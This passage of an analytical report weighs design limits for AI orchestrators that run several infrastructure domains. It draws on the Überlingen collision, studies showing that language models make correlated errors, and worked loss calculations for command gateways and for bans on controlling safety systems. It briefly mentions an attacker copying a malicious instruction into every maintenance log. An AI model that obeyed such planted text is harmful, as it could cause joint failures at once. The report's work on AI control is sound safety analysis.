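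| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew tell the controller that they are descending |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and kept descending, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

BFU found that the international rules, the manufacturer's instructions and the airlines' procedures for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the pilot's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably read as giving the controller priority. BFU concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

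The 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision is a strong argument against dividing authority without deciding whose instructions take priority in a conflict. The onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) and the air traffic controller were independent, but this did not help because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. A domain limit could create the same problem if two orchestrators could affect the same equipment.

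However, regulators kept the two systems separate. MiGFlug reports that in November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) ruled that a TCAS instruction takes precedence over a controller's. Japan had asked for the same change after two of its airliners nearly collided in 2001. The rule favors a narrow device that takes its own measurements over a controller with a wider view. By the same reasoning, an orchestrator should give way to a fire alarm or a shutdown system, however many domains it coordinates.

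Überlingen also supports the argument about recovery staff. BFU found that the Swiss air navigation company had for years let one controller work alone on quiet nights while a colleague rested. The lone controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft properly separated. A person who has to take over four domains from an orchestrator could face the same overload, even though the orchestrator itself doesn't get tired.

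### Do separate copies make separate mistakes?

Giving each domain its own orchestrator reduces q only if the orchestrators do not fail together. The evidence so far suggests that copies of the same model tend to fail together, though it comes from test questions rather than commands to equipment.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed an assignment in which 53 people on a graduate course asked OpenAI models hard science and mathematics questions, 50 times each. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, it was consistently wrong for everyone who tried them, even though the participants wrote their own prompts. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models get many more such questions right. But the result shows that a model can repeat a mistake so consistently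 that agreement among its copies looks like confirmation.

Errors coincide less between different models than between repeated runs of one model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this on a scale where 0 means errors are unrelated and 1 means they always occur on the same questions. Repeated runs of one model had an error correlation of 0.80, while different models of similar accuracy had 0.42. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims, mainly by reading signals inside the models. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

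If two models each err with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The next table applies this formula to two orchestrators that each make a particular mistake 1 time in 100. The correlations come from tests with much higher error rates, so the results are illustrations rather than estimates.

| Pair of models | Error correlation | Both wrong |
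|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1 time in 10,000 |
| Different families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 | about 1 in 370 |
| Same family (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | about 1 in 270 |
| Different models of similar accuracy (Chen) | 0.42 | about 1 in 230 |
| Repeated runs of one model (Chen) | 0.80 | about 1 in 125 |
| Always wrong together | 1 | 1 in 100 |

Two runs of one model are barely better than a single run. Using two different models helps, but the chance that both are wrong is still dozens of times what it would be if their errors were independent.

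In Gorbett and colleagues' own tests, mixing families made even less difference. Two models from one family both accepted the same false claims 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another method of reading the models, mixing families made the result slightly worse. Mixing helped so little partly because the models were wrong fairly often, so many of their errors would have coincided by chance. When errors are rare, correlation accounts for most joint mistakes, and mixing families should help more.

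Correlations between pairs can also understate the danger to a larger group. In the four-domain example, the correlation between any two domains is only about 0.1, yet all four fail together 100,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The same pairwise figures would fit a site where two domains sometimes fail together but all four never do. Chen proves that, with three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail together.

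Chen's measurements show this effect. A group of 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small models to the strongest then available, all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted less than half that rate. Chen describes the excess with the same kind of formula as the four-domain calculation, assuming that every model fails certain questions and that errors on the rest are independent. Under that formula, adding models cannot reduce the rate of joint failure below the share of questions that every model fails.

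The form of the question mattered too. When Chen gave models 79 multiple-choice science questions, each was answered correctly by at least one model, but when the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, there were ten that no model got right. An orchestrator that writes its own commands is probably closer to the second test, which is a reason to let it choose only from a short list of approved actions.

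Voting among models does not reliably correct their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

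In all of these tests, every model received the same question, but an orchestrator for ventilation and another for door access normally receive different data. They could share a weakness for years without it affecting both on the same day. The correlations may therefore overstate how often separate domains would fail together in ordinary use.

They are more relevant when every domain faces the same problem at once, such as a false electricity price, a rare storm, or a malicious instruction that an attacker has copied into every maintenance log. A bad update could have a similar effect without any unusual input. Owners who give each domain its own copy of a model should look for these shared triggers first.

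### Five designs compared

In the loss formula, a design can reduce q, the chance that all the domains fail together, or M, the loss if they do. The next example uses invented figures for a site where one orchestrator commands four domains.

A single failure costs £1 million and a joint failure £40 million. Each year there are 10 chances in 10,000 of a joint failure. A false reading or another error in the running orchestrator accounts for three of them, stolen credentials for two, a flaw in the underlying model for four, and a bad update from the supplier for one. The table assumes that:

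- with a domain limit, each domain has its own orchestrator and credentials, but all use the same model
- with different models, each domain also has its own supplier, and shared flaws cause half as many joint failures
- with a consequence limit, engineers restrict the orchestrator's commands so that a joint failure costs no more than £10 million
- with the ban, independent protection turns most accidents into safe shutdowns, so a joint failure costs £8 million
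- command gateways stop nine in ten harmful commands but do not help with a bad update.

| Design | Joint failures in 10,000 years | Cost of a joint failure | Extra expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unrestricted orchestrator | 10 | £40 million | £36,000 |
| Domain limit of one | 5 | £40 million | £18,000 |
| Different model for each domain | 2 | £40 million | £7,200 |
| Command gateways | 1.9 | £40 million | £6,840 |
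| Consequence limit | 10 | £10 million | £6,000 |
| Ban on commanding both a process and its protection | 10 | £8 million | £4,000 |

Other assumptions would change the ranking of the designs. If the gateways stopped only half of the harmful commands, they would do slightly worse than the domain limit. The example is more useful for showing what each design depends on than for ranking them.

The domain limit halves the extra loss, saving £18,000 a year, but it also removes any gains from coordinating the domains under one orchestrator. If those gains were worth £50,000 a year in energy and maintenance, the limit would pay only if a joint failure cost more than about £104 million. A joint failure might well cost more than that in a hospital or a power grid, but probably not in an office building. An owner who could not survive a £40 million loss, or whose systems could kill people if they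 failed together, might reasonably accept the limit even if a joint failure would cost less.

Using different models reduces the risk further, but the owner must buy, test and maintain four products instead of one, and that work may introduce mistakes. As with the domain limit, the four orchestrators may also issue conflicting commands unless someone decides which takes priority.

The consequence limit keeps the benefits of coordination, but it depends on the estimate of M. If engineers estimated the cost of a joint failure at £10 million and it turned out to be £100 million, the extra loss would be £96,000 a year. Under the domain limit, the extra loss from the same failure would be £48,000 a year. Limiting the number of domains is therefore a reasonable precaution where nobody has studied how the domains affect one another.

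Banning an orchestrator from controlling both a process and the safety systems that protect it costs very little, because few savings depend on bypassing a shutdown system or silencing a fire alarm. Inspectors can check the orchestrator's permissions without estimating how large a loss it could cause. But the ban helps only where independent safety systems exist and can handle the whole failure. It would do little to reduce the risk from an orchestrator that controls a fleet of home batteries or a ship that cannot safely stop its engine.

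Command gateways preserve coordination too, and they reduce the harm from several causes at once. The example assumes that they stop nine in ten harmful commands, which is its least supported figure. No experiment has measured this rate across several critical domains, and gateways can miss dangerous combinations of commands, as in the battery room. If all four gateways run the same software, they also become a new shared cause of harm.

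An owner can use both the ban and the gateways. In this example, that would reduce the extra expected loss to £760 a year and still let one orchestrator coordinate all four domains. This figure assumes the two safeguards fail independently, so they should not share sensors.

None of the five would necessarily prevent an outage like CrowdStrike's across many sites, which calls for staged updates as well.

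### Published proposals

No published proposal appears to cap the number of domains one AI may control. Recent proposals focus instead on consequences, dependence on suppliers and the ability to recover.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls for governments and companies to make AI in critical infrastructure more resilient before problems become too expensive to fix. Its remedies draw on established ways of introducing risky technology into critical systems. It compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and notes that utilities still struggle with the resulting attacks.

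Three of Carnegie's concerns are relevant to a domain limit. The first is that AI investment is concentrated in a handful of companies. Giving every domain its own orchestrator would not change this if one of those companies supplied them all.

Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace human workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in. In the four-domain calculation, this would make M grow over time. A site that can safely share an orchestrator while it has four repair crews may not be able to once it has only one.

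Finally, AI depends on the infrastructure it helps to run, because data centres need electricity, water and communications. If an orchestrator in a remote data centre helped to manage the local grid, a blackout could disable the orchestrator just when staff needed it to restore power. This could happen even if the orchestrator controlled only one domain. The owner would need a way to restart the grid without the orchestrator, and staff who had practised using it.

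Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose something closer to a consequence limit. They match four modes of human oversight to infrastructure sectors according to task complexity, risk level and the severity of the consequences. They argue that AI designed for statistically predictable uncertainty handles cascading failures badly, since these go beyond what it was trained on. If so, a good record in normal conditions is weak evidence of how an orchestrator would behave when several domains are failing.

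In November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* made 18 recommendations to Congress and the US administration, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The coalition wants US policy on AI security to make operational resilience a central goal. Its recommendations include stronger basic cybersecurity and wider use of AI to defend industrial networks. Defensive AI could become an orchestrator if it had permission to disconnect equipment in several domains, so an owner would need to apply any limit to it too.

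Like CISA, Lee wants companies to remain able to run without AI. He also advises them to record which operations depend on it and to ask suppliers to commit to continuing the service. He expects a downturn in the AI market at some point and warns that a product could disappear overnight. An owner could test its readiness for such a loss by switching off the orchestrator in every domain at once, under controlled conditions, and measuring how long staff take to restore normal service. Testing one domain at a time would not show whether there were enough staff to recover all of them together.
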